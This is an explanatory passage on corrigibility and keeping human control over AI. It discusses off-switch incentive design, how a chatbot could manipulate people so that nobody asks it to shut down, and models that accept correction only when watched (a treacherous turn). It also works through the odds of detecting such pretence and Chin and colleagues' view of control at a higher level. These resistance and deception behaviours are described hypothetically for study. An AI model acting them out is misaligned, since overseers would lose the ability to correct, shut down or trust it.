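Another approach is to design the machine to accept correction, whatever its other goals. Researchers call such a machine corrigible. This would remove the contest that Aguirre describes. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who say that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but that its designers decide its goals.

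Designing a scoring system that leaves a machine's off switch under human control is difficult. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if somebody shuts it down first. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers give it 12 for being shut down, it has a reason to alarm people so that they press the switch. If they make the scores equal, the machine gains nothing by interfering, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successor. Nate Soares and colleagues described difficulties of this kind in 2015.

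Obedience alone does not leave people in control either. A chatbot might shut down whenever a person asks, but steer every conversation so that nobody asks. It must also avoid improperly influencing whether people ask. Improper influence is much harder to test for than disobedience, because any useful answer affects what people decide.

None of these specification problems proves that a corrigible machine is impossible. With learned models, training may also fail to produce the disposition the designers specified. A model that scores well for accepting correction may really accept it, or may have learned to accept it only when someone is likely to be checking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the worst case a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

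Tests can distinguish the two kinds of model only if the pretence sometimes fails. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is pretending, and that a pretender would slip once in a thousand independent tests. After 5,000 clean tests, the chance that it is pretending falls below 0.1 per cent. If a pretender would slip only once in a million tests, the same clean record leaves the chance at almost 10 per cent. More capable models might pretend better, so the same tests could become less informative as their results become more important. Reading a model's internal calculations could help, since a pretender has to work out whether it is being tested, but only if researchers can recognise that calculation.

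### Keeping control of what matters

Chin and colleagues think people don't need to control every AI, because they can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A town that can't direct any of its food suppliers' AI systems still controls what it cares about if it can reliably get food and can switch suppliers when one fails. Chin and colleagues consider the claim that people have "lost control" incomplete until someone specifies which people have lost control of what.

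This removes an assumption behind many of the arguments, that someone who can't control a machine must also lose control of everything the machine affects. It also suggests practical precautions that don't depend on understanding any AI, such as keeping spare suppliers.

The precautions work only while the uncontrolled systems do not interfere with the alternatives. A machine that meets the economic model's three conditions would seek the suppliers' land and electricity for its own use. Chin and colleagues also discuss work by Kulveit and others on a slower danger, in which economies and states stop serving people because of the incentives they face as AI spreads. The town's suppliers might then all change in the same way, without any of them rebelling.

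Their own account of control allows for this. It requires, among other things, that the goals of a system's parts agree well enough with the system's overall goal wherever they overlap. The town could still get its food if a quite badly aligned AI affected only a few replaceable suppliers, but not if it ran all the suppliers.
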